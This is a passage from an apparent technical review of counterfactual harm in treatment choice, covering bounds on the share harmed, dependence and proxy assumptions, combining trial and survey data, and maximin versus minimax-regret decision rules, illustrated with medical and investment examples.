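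Kallus's method fits the models on one part of the data, applies them to another part and uses the observed outcomes there to correct the predictions. Its most useful property is that, in a large trial where the chance of receiving each treatment is known, poor models make the range too wide but do not exclude the true harm. H_high averages the smaller of p0(x) and 1 − p1(x) for each person, so using the larger one by mistake raises the average. Misjudging whether an action helps or hurts a group on average similarly lowers H_low. When poor models widen the range, a rule that guards against worst-case harm is more cautious than necessary.

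Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that compared standard benefits for unemployed people with publicly run and privately run job counselling. The good outcome was finding work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect. The smallest possible harm was zero when calculated without personal characteristics, but when they were included, both it and the lower end of its confidence interval were above zero. Some people who would have found work under private counselling must therefore have remained unemployed under public counselling. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling.

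### Assuming that outcomes go together

Traits that nobody recorded, such as general fitness, may also help a patient under every action. A designer might therefore assume non-negative dependence, meaning that people who would do well under the default are at least as likely as others to do well under the action. Their chance of doing badly under the action is then at most 1 − p1. Since they make up a share p0 of the population,

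h ≤ p0(1 − p1).

In the running example, this lowers H_high from 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is the harm of treatment 2 in the model with three independent traits. If the assumption holds separately among mild and severe cases, their limits are 0.09 and 0.03 respectively, so the overall limit is 0.06.

Scauda and colleagues also let the designer choose how strong the dependence must be. They measure it by the odds ratio

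θ = (p0 − h)(1 − p1 − h) / [h(p1 − p0 + h)],

which multiplies the two shares of people for whom the action makes no difference and divides by the product of the shares harmed and helped. Independent outcomes have θ = 1, and a larger θ means that good outcomes under the two actions go together more closely. If θ is at least some chosen value, the largest possible harm is the solution between 0 and min(p0, 1 − p1) of

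(θ − 1)h² + [θ(p1 − p0) + p0 + 1 − p1]h − p0(1 − p1) = 0

at that value. For the running example, this gives:

| Smallest odds ratio allowed | Largest possible harm |
|---|---|
| 0 (no assumption) | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12.7% |
| 1 (non-negative dependence) | 10% |
| 2 | 7.3% |
| 5 | 4.2% |
| 10 | 2.5% |

*Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) instead uses the correlation between the two outcomes, as judged by experts. Scauda and colleagues consider correlations harder to interpret, because the success rates restrict which values are possible. In the running example, the harm is 0.1 − 0.2r, where r is the correlation, so r must be between −0.5 and 0.5. An expert who believed the outcomes were strongly related might suggest 0.7, which is impossible.

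The argument for positive dependence is that lasting traits affect a person's outcome whatever the treatment. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) gives genetic predisposition as an example and reports a positive correlation, typically above 0.5, in every one of more than 30 real datasets. But it treats the correlation as untestable, so these estimates must rest on further assumptions.

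Some traits could also affect the treated and untreated outcomes in opposite directions. A strong immune response might help a patient survive the disease untreated but cause a dangerous reaction to the drug. A designer who suspects this should not assume non-negative dependence, even if it is common elsewhere.

Similar assumptions exist for other kinds of outcome. *Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) applies an odds ratio to ordered categories by splitting them into "low" and "high" at different points. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) uses a copula, a function that describes how two outcomes are related separately from how each is distributed. In the example with means of 0 and 1, assuming a normal copula with a correlation of at least 0 lowers the largest expected harm from 0.40 to 0.20. Part of that reduction depends on the additional assumption that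 the copula is normal.

The strongest version of the idea is monotonicity, the assumption that the action never makes anyone worse off, which sets the harm to zero. This can be reasonable when the action only adds an option people can ignore, but not for a drug with serious side effects. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) develops several monotonicity assumptions for ordered outcomes, which may narrow the range or reduce it to a single value.

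### Adding data on what patients choose

Observational data can also narrow the range, because people's choices may reflect unmeasured aspects of their health. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, give a much-debated example of an invented drug for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, 49% of both men and women survive with the drug and 21% survive without it. From the trial alone, the share of people harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 21%. In a later survey, 70% of each sex choose to take the drug. Among men, 70% survive whether or not they chose the drug. Among women, 27% of those who chose it survive, compared with 70% of those who avoided it. Mueller and Pearl conclude that the drug harms no women but 21% of men.

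If all men take the drug, 49% survive, but if they choose for themselves, 70% survive. At least 21% must therefore survive by avoiding a drug that would have killed them. The share harmed can't be higher, because only 21% of men would survive untreated.

A woman whom the drug would save survives if she chooses it and dies if she avoids it. Women who chose it and survived make up 19% of all women, and those who avoided it and died make up 9%, so the drug can save at most 28%. The average effect, which is the share saved minus the share harmed, is also 28 points, so the drug harms no women.

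These arguments are part of a general result that Tian and Pearl derived in 2000. Let f be the survival rate among people who choose for themselves. Then

H_low = max{0, p0 − p1, f − p1, p0 − f}

H_high = min{p0, 1 − p1, A, B + p0 − p1},

where A is the share of people who either chose treatment and died or avoided it and survived, and B is the share who either chose it and survived or avoided it and died. Everyone whom the treatment would harm belongs to the people counted in A, and everyone whom it would help belongs to those counted in B.

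If 90% of patients in the running example survived when they chose for themselves, the treatment would have to harm at least 10%, even though it raises average survival by 30 percentage points.

Dawid and Senn obtain the same limits by treating the choice that a patient would like to make as a hidden characteristic. The survey gives the survival of people who got what they wanted. Subtracting them from the trial results gives the survival of people who got the opposite:

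| | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose it (70%) | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would avoid it (30%) | 0% | 70% |
| Women who would choose it (70%) | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would avoid it (30%) | 100% | 70% |

The example gives exact figures because each row contains a 0% or a 100%. Every man whom the drug would save chooses it, and every man whom it would kill avoids it. This is hard to imagine in practice. With the same trial results but a different survey, Dawid and Senn find a range of 0 to 12%, narrower than the trial's 0 to 21% but still far from a single number. Scauda and colleagues also note that real data rarely determine harm exactly.

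The calculation assumes that a person responds to a drug in the same way whether they chose it or a trial assigned it to them. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that fears and expectations in a trial can make this false. The calculation also assumes that the trial and the survey describe the same population. Dawid and Senn find that implausible and cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, which had two parts with almost identical protocols. Patients in the two parts differed at the start, and even those who took the same drug, lumiracoxib, had different outcomes in the two parts. A trial and a survey are likely to differ more than these two parts did.

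Dawid and Senn object still more strongly to using the result. A doctor with a harm aversion λ above about 1.3 would refuse the drug to all men, because the average effect of 0.28 would be smaller than the penalty of 0.21λ. Male survival would then be 21% instead of 49%. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) argues more generally that when the outcome is death, more people will usually die under a policy chosen for its counterfactual harm. This criticism of the objective applies to any positive λ that changes a decision, but the bounds on harm may still be correct.

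The example also suggests a better policy than refusing all men. If a doctor can ask men whether they want the drug, and their answers match the choices in the survey, following their wishes gives 70% survival. Mueller and Pearl suggest that the result is a reason to look for markers that identify the men at risk. Scauda and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that women should get the drug first if there is not enough for everyone. In a later reply to Mueller and Pearl, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue that people will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings whether or not they accept counterfactuals.

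Someone who rejects counterfactuals can still use the limits on harm. Shahn and Stensrud (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, reinterpret these as limits on what a doctor's judgement could achieve. A perfect doctor would treat everyone except the people whom treatment harms, so no doctor could improve on treating everyone by more than H_high. If H_high is 0.1 in the running example, no method of selecting patients can raise survival above 90%.

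### Proxies and causal pathways

Some recent methods narrow the range, sometimes to a single number, by assuming more about how a recorded variable relates to the potential outcomes. Shahn and Madigan (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, use a characteristic that predicts the untreated outcome as a proxy for it. They assume that among people who would have the same outcome untreated, the characteristic does not help predict the outcome with treatment.

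Suppose that severity meets this condition in the running example. Let a be the chance of surviving on treatment for someone who would survive untreated, and b the chance for someone who would not. Both must be the same for mild and severe cases, so

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.9 for mild cases

0.1a + 0.9b = 0.7 for severe cases.

The solution is a = 0.925 and b = 0.675. Half of all patients would survive untreated, and treatment kills 7.5% of those survivors, so it harms 3.75% of all patients. Without the assumption, the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 10% given the same data. But severity probably does not meet the condition, because among patients who would survive untreated, the severe cases may still be weaker and more likely to die from the treatment.

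Knowing how a treatment works can also lower the upper limit on its harm. Suppose that the treatment in the running example affects survival only by dissolving a clot, and that this happens in 40% of treated patients and no untreated ones. The other 60% have the same outcome either way, so the treatment can help or harm at most 40% in total. The share it helps must exceed the share it harms by 30 percentage points, so it harms at most 5%. Variables on the path from treatment to outcome, such as the clot, are called mediators. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (2026) shows that a mediator can lower the upper limit even when the treatment also affects the outcome in other ways, if certain independence conditions hold. The lower limit stays the same.

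Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, give a general method for cases where only part of the causal structure is known. They write each piece of knowledge as a constraint on the unknown probabilities, and a computer then searches for the smallest and largest values that satisfy all the constraints. This avoids deriving a new formula for each combination of assumptions.

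*Same Predictions, Different Harms* (2026) calculates harm ranges for patient world models, which simulate how patients would respond to treatment. It assumes limits on both the dependence between outcomes and the effect that bypasses the mediator, and warns that conclusions about safety can be invalid if these assumptions are wrong.

A designer may also want to know which pathway causes the harm. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) derives separate ranges for harm that passes through a mediator, such as a toxic side effect, and harm that does not. These two harms need not add up to the total harm. In one of the paper's examples, the direct effect of a treatment would harm half of the population, but its effect through the mediator offsets the loss. The reverse is true for the other half. No one's final outcome changes, so the total harm is zero, although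 each pathway harms 50% of the population. Calculating these ranges requires that no unrecorded factor affects both the mediator and the outcome, which randomising the treatment does not ensure.

### Which assumptions data can refute

Data can contradict some of these assumptions, though passing a test does not show that an assumption is true.

| Assumption | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
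| The treatment never harms anyone | Average outcomes are worse with treatment in some group, or survival under free choice lies outside the range from p0 to p1 |
| Non-negative dependence among people with the same recorded characteristics | No trial result can refute it, but data on choices can if H_low exceeds p0(1 − p1) |
| The trial and the survey describe the same people, who respond in the same way in both | The share of all people who chose a treatment and had a given outcome exceeds the share with that outcome when everyone gets the treatment |
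| A proxy matters only through the untreated outcome | The equations give a probability below 0 or above 1, or a further group does not fit the solution |
| The treatment works only through a mediator | The average effect is larger than the share of people whose mediator could have changed |

The French experiment, for example, refutes the assumption that public counselling never leaves anyone worse off than private counselling. Mueller and Pearl's survey of men refutes the assumption that the drug never harms anyone, because 70% of men survive when they choose whether to take it and only 49% survive when everyone takes it.

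The figures for men also contradict non-negative dependence, the assumption that men who would survive untreated are at least as likely as others to survive on the drug. That assumption would limit the harm to 0.21 × 0.51, or about 11%, so a designer who accepts Mueller and Pearl's figure of 21% can't also assume non-negative dependence. Without the survey, the designer couldn't detect the conflict, because p0 − p1 is never larger than p0(1 − p1).

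The same example barely passes the test for combining a trial with a survey. Men who chose the drug and survived make up 49% of all men, which equals the share who survive when everyone takes it. If 71% of the men who chose it had survived instead of 70%, the first figure would have been 49.7%, and the two datasets would have contradicted each other. Dawid and Senn's conditions for an exact answer require equalities like this one, so in real samples chance alone could easily produce an apparent contradiction.

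A trial can't help a designer choose between odds ratios of 1 and 10 for people with the same recorded characteristics. In the running example, that choice determines whether the largest possible harm is 10% or 2.5%, and the designer has to justify the choice with medical knowledge.

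## Choosing for the worst case

A designer who knows only the range of harm can replace the true harm in the penalty with H_high, as Richens and colleagues suggest. A doctor can apply this worst-case rule with only the success rates and a value for λ.

### The rule and its two cases

Acting is worth (p1 − p0) − λh more than the default. If λ is positive, this difference shrinks as h grows, so it is smallest when h = H_high. The default harms nobody in any compatible model, so its value is always p0. Acting therefore has the better worst case if and only if

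p1 − p0 ≥ λ × H_high.

Decision theorists call this way of choosing maximin, because it maximises the minimum.

When outcomes are either good or bad, H_high is the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1, so the rule has two cases. If p0 + p1 is less than 1, H_high is p0 and the condition becomes

p1 ≥ (1 + λ)p0.

If p0 + p1 is more than 1, H_high is 1 − p1 and the condition becomes

1 − p1 ≤ (1 − p0)/(1 + λ).

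To pass, the action must multiply the success rate by at least 1 + λ when good outcomes are rare, or divide the failure rate by at least 1 + λ when they are common. A drug that raises survival from 5% to 20% passes for any λ up to 3. A drug that raises survival from 95% to 98% cuts deaths from 5% to 2%, so it passes for any λ up to 1.5.

Ben-Michael and colleagues reach the same rule by looking for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss compared with never treating anyone. In terms of their gain u_g from a useful treatment, loss u_l from a harmful one and burden c, a doctor for whom u_l exceeds u_g should treat if

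p1 ≥ (u_l/u_g)p0 + c/u_g, when p0 + p1 < 1

p1 ≥ (u_g/u_l)p0 + (u_l − u_g + c)/u_l, when p0 + p1 ≥ 1.

Setting u_g = 1, u_l = 1 + λ and c = 0 gives the two conditions above. The dividing line is p0 + p1 = 1 because p0 + p1 − 1 is the share of people who do well either way minus the share who do badly either way.

Each case assumes a different extreme coupling. In the first, everyone who would have done well without the treatment does badly on it. In the second, everyone who does badly on the treatment would have done well without it. A death on the treatment then counts 1 + λ times as much as a death without it, whatever the cause of death. Unlike the original harm penalty, this substitute depends only on the success rates, so it can be calculated from trial data.

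Ben-Michael and colleagues' result also covers a doctor who thinks failing to save a patient is worse than killing one, which makes λ negative. For that doctor, the worst case is the smallest possible harm, and the rule is to treat whenever the average effect is at least c/u_g, the same rule as when λ is zero.

In the running example, p0 + p1 is 1.3, so the second case applies. Each treatment cuts deaths from 50% to 20%, a factor of 2.5, so the rule refuses both when λ exceeds 1.5. A doctor who knew the true couplings would accept treatment 1 at any λ, and would accept treatment 2 up to λ = 3 if it were the only one available. At λ = 2, a doctor following the worst-case rule withholds both treatments, and 50% of patients die instead of 20%.

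Below 1.5, the rule accepts both treatments but gives no reason to prefer treatment 1, because their success rates are equal. An agent that knows the model would never pick the more harmful of two equally effective treatments, but one that uses the upper bound might choose treatment 2.

### The guarantee on benefit and harm

Whenever the rule recommends acting, the action does at least 1 + λ units of good for each unit of harm in every compatible model. The proof uses the identity b = (p1 − p0) + h. If the rule recommends acting, p1 − p0 is at least λH_high, and H_high is at least h, so

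b = (p1 − p0) + h ≥ λH_high + h ≥ (1 + λ)h.

The same proof works for outcomes on a scale, with the difference in average utility in place of p1 − p0.

No rule based on the same data could recommend acting in more cases and keep this guarantee. Because the range is sharp, some model compatible with the data has harm equal to H_high. The benefit in that model is p1 − p0 + H_high, which is less than (1 + λ)H_high whenever p1 − p0 is less than λH_high.

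A trial also gives a minimum ratio of benefit to harm before anyone has chosen λ. It is 1 + (p1 − p0)/H_high, or 2.5 in the running example, where the treatment saves 50% of patients and kills 20% under the worst coupling. A hospital could publish this figure and let each doctor or patient decide whether it is high enough.

The guarantee limits the ratio of harm to benefit but not the amount of harm. At λ = 1, the rule accepts a treatment that may kill a fifth of the patients who take it, all of whom would otherwise have lived. The guarantee also depends on any assumptions used to calculate H_high. In the running example, assuming non-negative dependence raises the largest acceptable λ from 1.5 to 3, and assuming an odds ratio of at least 10 raises it to about 12. If the assumption is false, the true ratio of benefit to harm may be below 1 + λ.

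### Applying the rule to groups

If the trial recorded patients' characteristics, a doctor can apply the rule separately to each group of patients who share them. This also gives the best worst case for the whole population, as long as the coupling in one group does not restrict the coupling in another. In *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*, D'Adamo (2022) calls a set of possibilities with this property "rectangular".

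Dividing patients into groups can make the loss of survival from following the rule much smaller. In the earlier example of mild and severe cases, the largest possible harm is 10% in each group. A doctor following the rule would not treat mild cases at any positive λ, since treatment does them no good on average. The doctor would treat severe cases up to λ = 6, since treatment raises their survival from 10% to 70%. Overall survival would then be 80%, the same as if everyone were treated. A doctor who had only the pooled rates would treat nobody once λ exceeded 1.5.

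More information can also lower survival. Suppose that treatment raises survival from 50% to 90% in one half of the population and from 50% to 70% in the other. At λ = 1, a doctor who knows only the pooled survival rates, 50% without treatment and 80% with it, treats everyone because the average effect of 0.3 exceeds the penalty of 0.2. A doctor who can tell the two halves apart withholds treatment from the second, where the average effect is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.3. Overall survival is then 70% instead of 80%, which is a worse result if the treatment actually harms nobody.

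Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, constructs a similar paradox for observational data. An analyst uses bounds that allow for an unrecorded factor that might distort the comparison between treated and untreated people, although no such factor exists. The analyst makes the right choice for the population as a whole, but the wrong one for a subgroup when deciding for each subgroup separately.

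### Alice's investment without a model

Not knowing the model makes an especially large difference in the investment example of Richens and colleagues. Alice's return has a mean and standard deviation of $100 each, and the clever trade adds $10 for certain. At any λ, an assistant that knows this prefers the trade to leaving the investment alone.

Suppose instead that the assistant has only two sets of records, one from investors whose assistants made the trade and one from investors whose assistants did not. Average returns are $110 in the first set and $100 in the second, with the same spread. These records fit a model in which everyone gains exactly $10. They also fit a model in which the trade reverses investors' fortunes, so that those who would have done best do worst. In the second model, an investor who would have been z standard deviations above average without the trade ends up z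 below average with it, and loses 200z − 10 dollars. Averaging over the investors who lose, and counting everyone else as zero, gives an expected harm of

200φ(0.05) − 10Φ(−0.05) ≈ 79.7 − 4.8 ≈ $75.

The worst-case rule accepts the trade only if 10 is at least 75λ, so it refuses once λ exceeds about 0.13. Even an assistant that counts losses slightly more than gains would turn down a free $10.

Knowing that returns with and without the trade go together helps, but the correlation has to be very high. If the two returns are jointly normal, the figures are:

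| What the assistant knows about the two returns | Largest expected harm | Refuses the trade once λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Only their separate distributions | $75 | 0.13 |
| Correlation of at least 0 | $52 | 0.19 |
| Correlation of at least 0.9 | $13 | 0.75 |
| Correlation of at least 0.99 | $2 | 5 |
| The trade adds $10 whatever the market does | $0 | Never refuses |

A fixed penalty for each person harmed does not solve the problem. The *Supplement to “Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities”* gives the corresponding worst-case rule, which compares the average gain with the penalty multiplied by the largest possible share harmed. The two sets of records are consistent with the trade leaving up to 96% of investors worse off, so the assistant would refuse it if the penalty were more than about $10.40 per person harmed.

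Worst-case harm aversion acts here much like an aversion to variance. If outcomes are normal with standard deviations σ0 under the default and σ1 under the action, pairing them in reverse order gives the individual changes a standard deviation of σ0 + σ1. When the average gain is small compared with that sum, the worst-case harm is roughly 0.4(σ0 + σ1) minus half of the average gain. The penalty therefore depends mostly on the spread of outcomes, even if the action did nothing to cause it, as with Alice's returns, where all of the spread comes from the market.

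Richens and colleagues object to a variance penalty for the same reason. With a penalty of 0.003 per unit of variance, for example, the trade is worth 110 − 30 = 80, while scaling the investment up by two-thirds is worth about 83.

In one respect, the worst-case rule does even worse than a variance penalty. Making the trade and leaving the investment alone both have a standard deviation of $100, so a variance penalty is the same for each. If these were the only two options, an assistant that penalised variance would take the $10. The worst-case rule doesn't penalise the default, which cannot harm Alice relative to itself, but it penalises the trade for the whole spread.

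The rule doesn't reliably prevent large gambles either. Multiplying the investment by 20 raises the average return by $1,900, and its worst-case expected harm is about $209. An assistant with a λ between 0.13 and about 9 would therefore reject the free $10 as too harmful but prefer the twentyfold gamble to leaving the investment alone.

### Measuring loss against a different policy

The worst-case rule compares each choice with never treating anyone. Ben-Michael and colleagues also consider a comparison with always treating, which leads to a bolder rule. In the running example at λ = 2, the largest possible losses are:

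| | Compared with never treating | Compared with always treating |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.1 | 0 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 0.3 |

A doctor who minimises the loss in the first column withholds the treatment, while one who minimises the loss in the second column gives it, even though both use the same trial, λ and definition of harm. They differ because the first assumes the worst case for treating, in which the treatment kills 20% of patients who would otherwise have lived, and the second assumes the worst case for withholding treatment, in which it kills none of them.

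Harm aversion can have no effect on the decision under the second comparison. The supplement shows that when harm counts more than benefit and treatment places no other burden on patients, the rule is to treat if p1 is at least p0. A doctor with λ = 100 would then give treatment 2, which the oracle rejects above λ = 3.

The default action, which is no treatment in both columns of the table, determines what counts as harm. The comparison policy is a separate choice, and it stays in place when the compatible models disagree about whether a change would be an improvement. Suppose a hospital currently treats severe cases and leaves mild ones untreated. If current practice is the comparison policy, the hospital changes how it handles a group only if the change is an improvement in every compatible model.

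D'Adamo attributes this use of an existing policy to Kallus and Zhou and notes that the decision-maker then has to specify and justify the policy. Choosing a policy of never treating gives the maximin rule again, so it is not a neutral choice.

Maximin doesn't settle which policy to compare with either, because the rule it gives depends on how the utilities are written. If every untreated patient has a utility of zero, maximin gives the same rule as comparing with never treating. If an untreated patient instead has a utility of u_l when the treatment would have harmed them and −u_g when it would have saved them, maximin gives the same rule as comparing with always treating. The oracle rule is the same in both cases, because the two sets of utilities differ only by an amount that depends on the patient's type and not on the doctor's decision.

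The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues leads to the cautious version because the trial determines the value of the default exactly. With observational data, even survival without treatment may be uncertain, and maximin can then mean two things. D’Adamo distinguishes maximin welfare, which maximises the lowest possible average outcome, from maximin impact, which maximises the lowest possible improvement over no treatment. Suppose that survival is between 20% and 60% without treatment and between 50% and 70% with it. Maximin welfare favours treatment because the worst case is 50% survival with it and 20% without, but maximin impact rejects treatment because it could lower survival from 60% to 50%.

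Cui illustrates the same ambiguity with a two-armed slot machine. Most players who see only the range for the difference between the payoffs would pull the same arm, but some might change their minds if they saw each payoff's range.

### Arguments for and against maximin

One argument for maximin is that it requires no opinion about which compatible model is more likely. A doctor could instead assign probabilities to the possible values of h and use the average, but no trial can favour one compatible model over another, so those probabilities would depend on the doctor's initial opinion. Maximin also provides a guarantee that other people can check from the published success rates.

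Choosing for the worst case also matches what many cautious people already do. Cui observes that when the range for a treatment's effect includes zero, most applied researchers would stay with standard care and wait for more conclusive studies. But a larger trial would not help here.

*Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) connects maximin with the principle of doing no harm. According to the paper, maximin secures a minimum outcome but often passes over high-potential treatments whose bounds are wide.

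In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) make a more serious criticism, which they trace to Savage (1951) and Manski (2004). They prove that under fairly general conditions, a policymaker who uses maximin can do no better than keep the status quo, whatever the data show. In one of their examples, a policymaker has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries and must decide whether to adopt it at home. The maximin choice is not to adopt it, however good the results were elsewhere.

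A policymaker who chooses for the worst case before seeing any data has to consider everything unknown, including the effects the data are supposed to estimate. In some possible states of the world, the new policy is no better than the status quo. If the status quo can be as bad in those states as in any other, no way of using the data can guarantee a better outcome than ignoring them and keeping the status quo.

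The worst-case rule for harm avoids this result because it takes the success rates as given and assumes the worst only about the coupling. At λ = 1, it accepts a treatment that raises survival from 50% to 80% but rejects one that raises it from 50% to 60%, so the data affect the decision. If a designer also assumed the worst about the success rates, the rule might never recommend treatment, because even a very large trial could by chance favour a treatment that lowers survival.

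Pessimism can be excessive even when it is limited to the coupling. In the running example, the worst case for treatment 2 is that everyone with the allergy is also robust. A doctor may think this very unlikely, but under the rule it counts as much as if it were certain. Ben-Michael and colleagues call the rule "overly cautious" in their hypothetical example, where it withholds treatment in many cases that the oracle would treat. They attribute this caution to the comparison with never treating.

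D'Adamo reports two common objections to maximin, that it is too conservative and that its decisions are especially sensitive to which possibilities are considered. He quotes a textbook by the statistician Berger that calls using maximin in actual decisions "definitely suspect". When D'Adamo applied maximin welfare and maximin impact to data from a job-training study, both rules recommended training nobody. The running example shows the sensitivity, since the largest acceptable λ ranges from 1.5 to about 12 depending on an odds ratio that no trial can test.

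These objections do not show that maximin is irrational. One way to reject a decision rule is to find another that does at least as well in every possible state and better in some. In the running example at λ = 2, treating is better if it harms fewer than 15% of patients and worse if it harms more, so neither choice can be rejected in favor of the other on this ground. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when the data leave open which choice is better and estimates are normally distributed, no rule can be rejected in this way. To do at least as well whether the new policy is good or bad, a rival rule would have to adopt it with the same probability, and with normally distributed estimates the two rules would then be practically identical.

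Cui concludes that no rule is best in general when the data give only a range, and that the choice of rule should reflect the attitudes of the people affected. This choice matters only if the range for the net value of acting includes zero. In the running example, the range is 0.3 − 0.2λ to 0.3, so a pessimist and an optimist would both treat if λ is below 1.5.

Above 1.5, a less pessimistic doctor could use the Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. With a weight of α on the best case, the doctor treats if

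0.3 − 0.2(1 − α)λ ≥ 0,

which allows λ to be as high as 1.5/(1 − α). With α = 0 this is the worst-case rule, and with α = 1 the doctor treats at any λ. Equal weights give a limit of 3, and D’Adamo shows that they lead to the same decisions as minimising the largest regret when the doctor is free to decide separately for each group.

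## Minimising the largest regret

A doctor who follows the worst-case rule guards against giving a treatment that does too much harm, but ignores the opposite mistake of withholding one that does little or none. The minimax-regret rule, which the statistician Savage proposed in 1951, takes both mistakes into account. When there is only one alternative to the default, the rule reduces to a short formula.

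### Regret against the oracle rule

The regret of a choice is the value lost by not choosing as the oracle rule would. Acting is worth (p1 − p0) − λh more than the default. If this net value is negative, the oracle chooses the default, so a doctor who acts has regret λh − (p1 − p0). If it is positive, the oracle acts, so a doctor who keeps to the default has regret (p1 − p0) − λh.

The doctor doesn't know h but can work out the largest regret that each choice could bring. Acting turns out worst if the harm is H_high, and not acting turns out worst if it is H_low. When the net value could be positive or negative, the largest regrets are

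λH_high − (p1 − p0) for acting

(p1 − p0) − λH_low for not acting.

The minimax-regret rule picks the choice with the smaller of these. That means acting if and only if

p1 − p0 ≥ λ × (H_low + H_high)/2.

A doctor who is not allowed to randomise therefore acts as if harm lay at the midpoint of its range. If the net value has the same sign across the whole range, the same choice is best in every compatible model, and the formula selects it.

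In the running example at λ = 2, the net value of treating runs from −0.1 to 0.3. The largest regret is 0.1 for treating and 0.3 for withholding treatment, so the regret rule selects treatment. The worst-case rule rejects it because its net value could be as low as −0.1. The regret rule allows treatment up to λ = 3, twice the worst-case rule's limit of 1.5.

Ben-Michael and colleagues derive the same rule in a different form. For a doctor who counts harm more than benefit, and a treatment that places no other burden on patients, their rule treats whenever the worst-case rule does and never treats when the average effect is negative. Between these cases it uses two thresholds. With u_g = 1 and u_l = 1 + λ, they become

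p1 ≥ (1 + λ/2)p0, when p0 + p1 < 1

1 − p1 ≤ (1 − p0)/(1 + λ/2), when p0 + p1 ≥ 1.

The midpoint formula gives the same two conditions. If the average effect is positive and the trial is the only evidence, H_low is zero, so the midpoint is half of H_high, where H_high is the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1. If the average effect is negative, the net value is negative even at the smallest possible harm, so neither version of the rule recommends treatment.

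The midpoint formula also matches their result for a doctor with a negative λ. At λ = −0.5, this doctor would give a treatment that lowered survival from 50% to 34%, which the worst-case rule would forbid.

### How much bolder the rule is

The two thresholds are those of the worst-case rule with λ cut in half. For a default that succeeds half the time, the rules require the following success rates before acting:

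| λ | Success rate required by the worst-case rule | Success rate required by the regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The gap is widest at moderate values of λ. When λ is very large, both rules accept only treatments that almost always succeed.

Keeping the worst-case rule and choosing a smaller λ gives different results from the regret rule once there is evidence that some harm occurs. Suppose patients in the running example can also choose for themselves, and 60% choose the treatment and survive, 30% avoid it and survive, and 10% die. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, the treatment then harms between 10% and 20% of patients. The midpoint rises from 10% to 15%, so the largest λ at which the regret rule selects treatment falls from 3 to 2. The worst-case limit stays at 1.5 because H_high has not changed. If further evidence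 showed that the harm was exactly 20%, the regret rule would apply the full penalty of 0.2λ, whereas a worst-case rule with half the λ would apply only 0.1λ.

Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the rules on data from 5,735 intensive-care patients, some of whom had a diagnostic catheter inserted into the pulmonary artery. As they increased the weight on harm, both rules recommended the catheter for fewer patients, but the regret rule's recommendations changed less sharply.

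The extra boldness makes little difference to Alice's investment. If her assistant has only the two sets of records, the midpoint of the bounds on the clever trade's expected harm is about $37, so the assistant refuses the trade once λ exceeds about 0.27, instead of 0.13. It still prefers the twentyfold gamble to leaving the investment alone until λ reaches about 10.

### The midpoint for ordered outcomes

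Zhang and colleagues find a midpoint rule for ordered categories, but it uses the share of people who benefit instead of the share harmed. A person benefits if treatment would put them in a better category. Treating someone who benefits brings a gain, and treating anyone else brings a loss. If the loss is a fraction r of the gain, the oracle treats when the share who benefit exceeds r/(1 + r). The regret rule treats when the midpoint of the range for that share exceeds the same threshold.

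In the earlier example with three categories, the share who benefit could be anywhere from 10% to 70%, so the midpoint is 40%. If gains and losses are equally large, the midpoint is below the 50% threshold for treatment. It exceeds the threshold only if the loss is less than two-thirds of the gain.

This objective counts people whom the treatment leaves in the same category together with those it makes worse off, so it is not a harm penalty. A treatment that helped 40% of people and changed nothing for the rest would get the same score as one that helped 40% and harmed 60%. A designer who cares mainly about harm would have to count the people left unchanged separately from those harmed.

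### Why the midpoint is not an estimate of harm

The midpoint matters because the two regrets grow at the same rate. In the running example at λ = 2, treating and not treating are equally good if the treatment harms 15% of patients. Each percentage point of harm above 15% adds two points to the regret of treating, and each percentage point below it adds two points to the regret of withholding treatment. The larger possible regret therefore depends only on which end of the range is farther from 15%. The upper end is 5 points away and the lower end is 15 points away, so withholding treatment could be the larger mistake.

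This calculation doesn't depend on how likely each amount of harm is. A doctor who believed that every value in the range was equally likely would make the same choices by averaging over them, but the regret rule doesn't require that belief. In the running example, the midpoint of 10% equals the harm of treatment 2 in the model with three independent traits. This coincidence comes from the 50% survival rate without treatment. For a drug that raises survival from 95% to 98%, the midpoint is 1%, while independent outcomes would give a harm of 1.9%.

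The difference between a midpoint and an estimate affects decisions when a doctor has to treat several groups alike. D'Adamo shows that the regret rule then no longer adds up the midpoints of the groups' net values. It counts a group at the top of its range if treatment certainly benefits the group, at the bottom if treatment certainly makes the group worse off, and at twice the midpoint if the better choice is uncertain.

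Suppose half of a hospital's patients are like those in the running example. The other half would all survive untreated, but the treatment would kill 5% of them. At λ = 2, the net value of treating the first half is between −0.1 and 0.3, with a midpoint of 0.1. For the second half it is exactly −0.05 − 2 × 0.05 = −0.15. If the hospital had to treat everyone or no one, a manager who used the midpoint as the estimate for the first half would calculate an average net value of −0.025 and treat no one.

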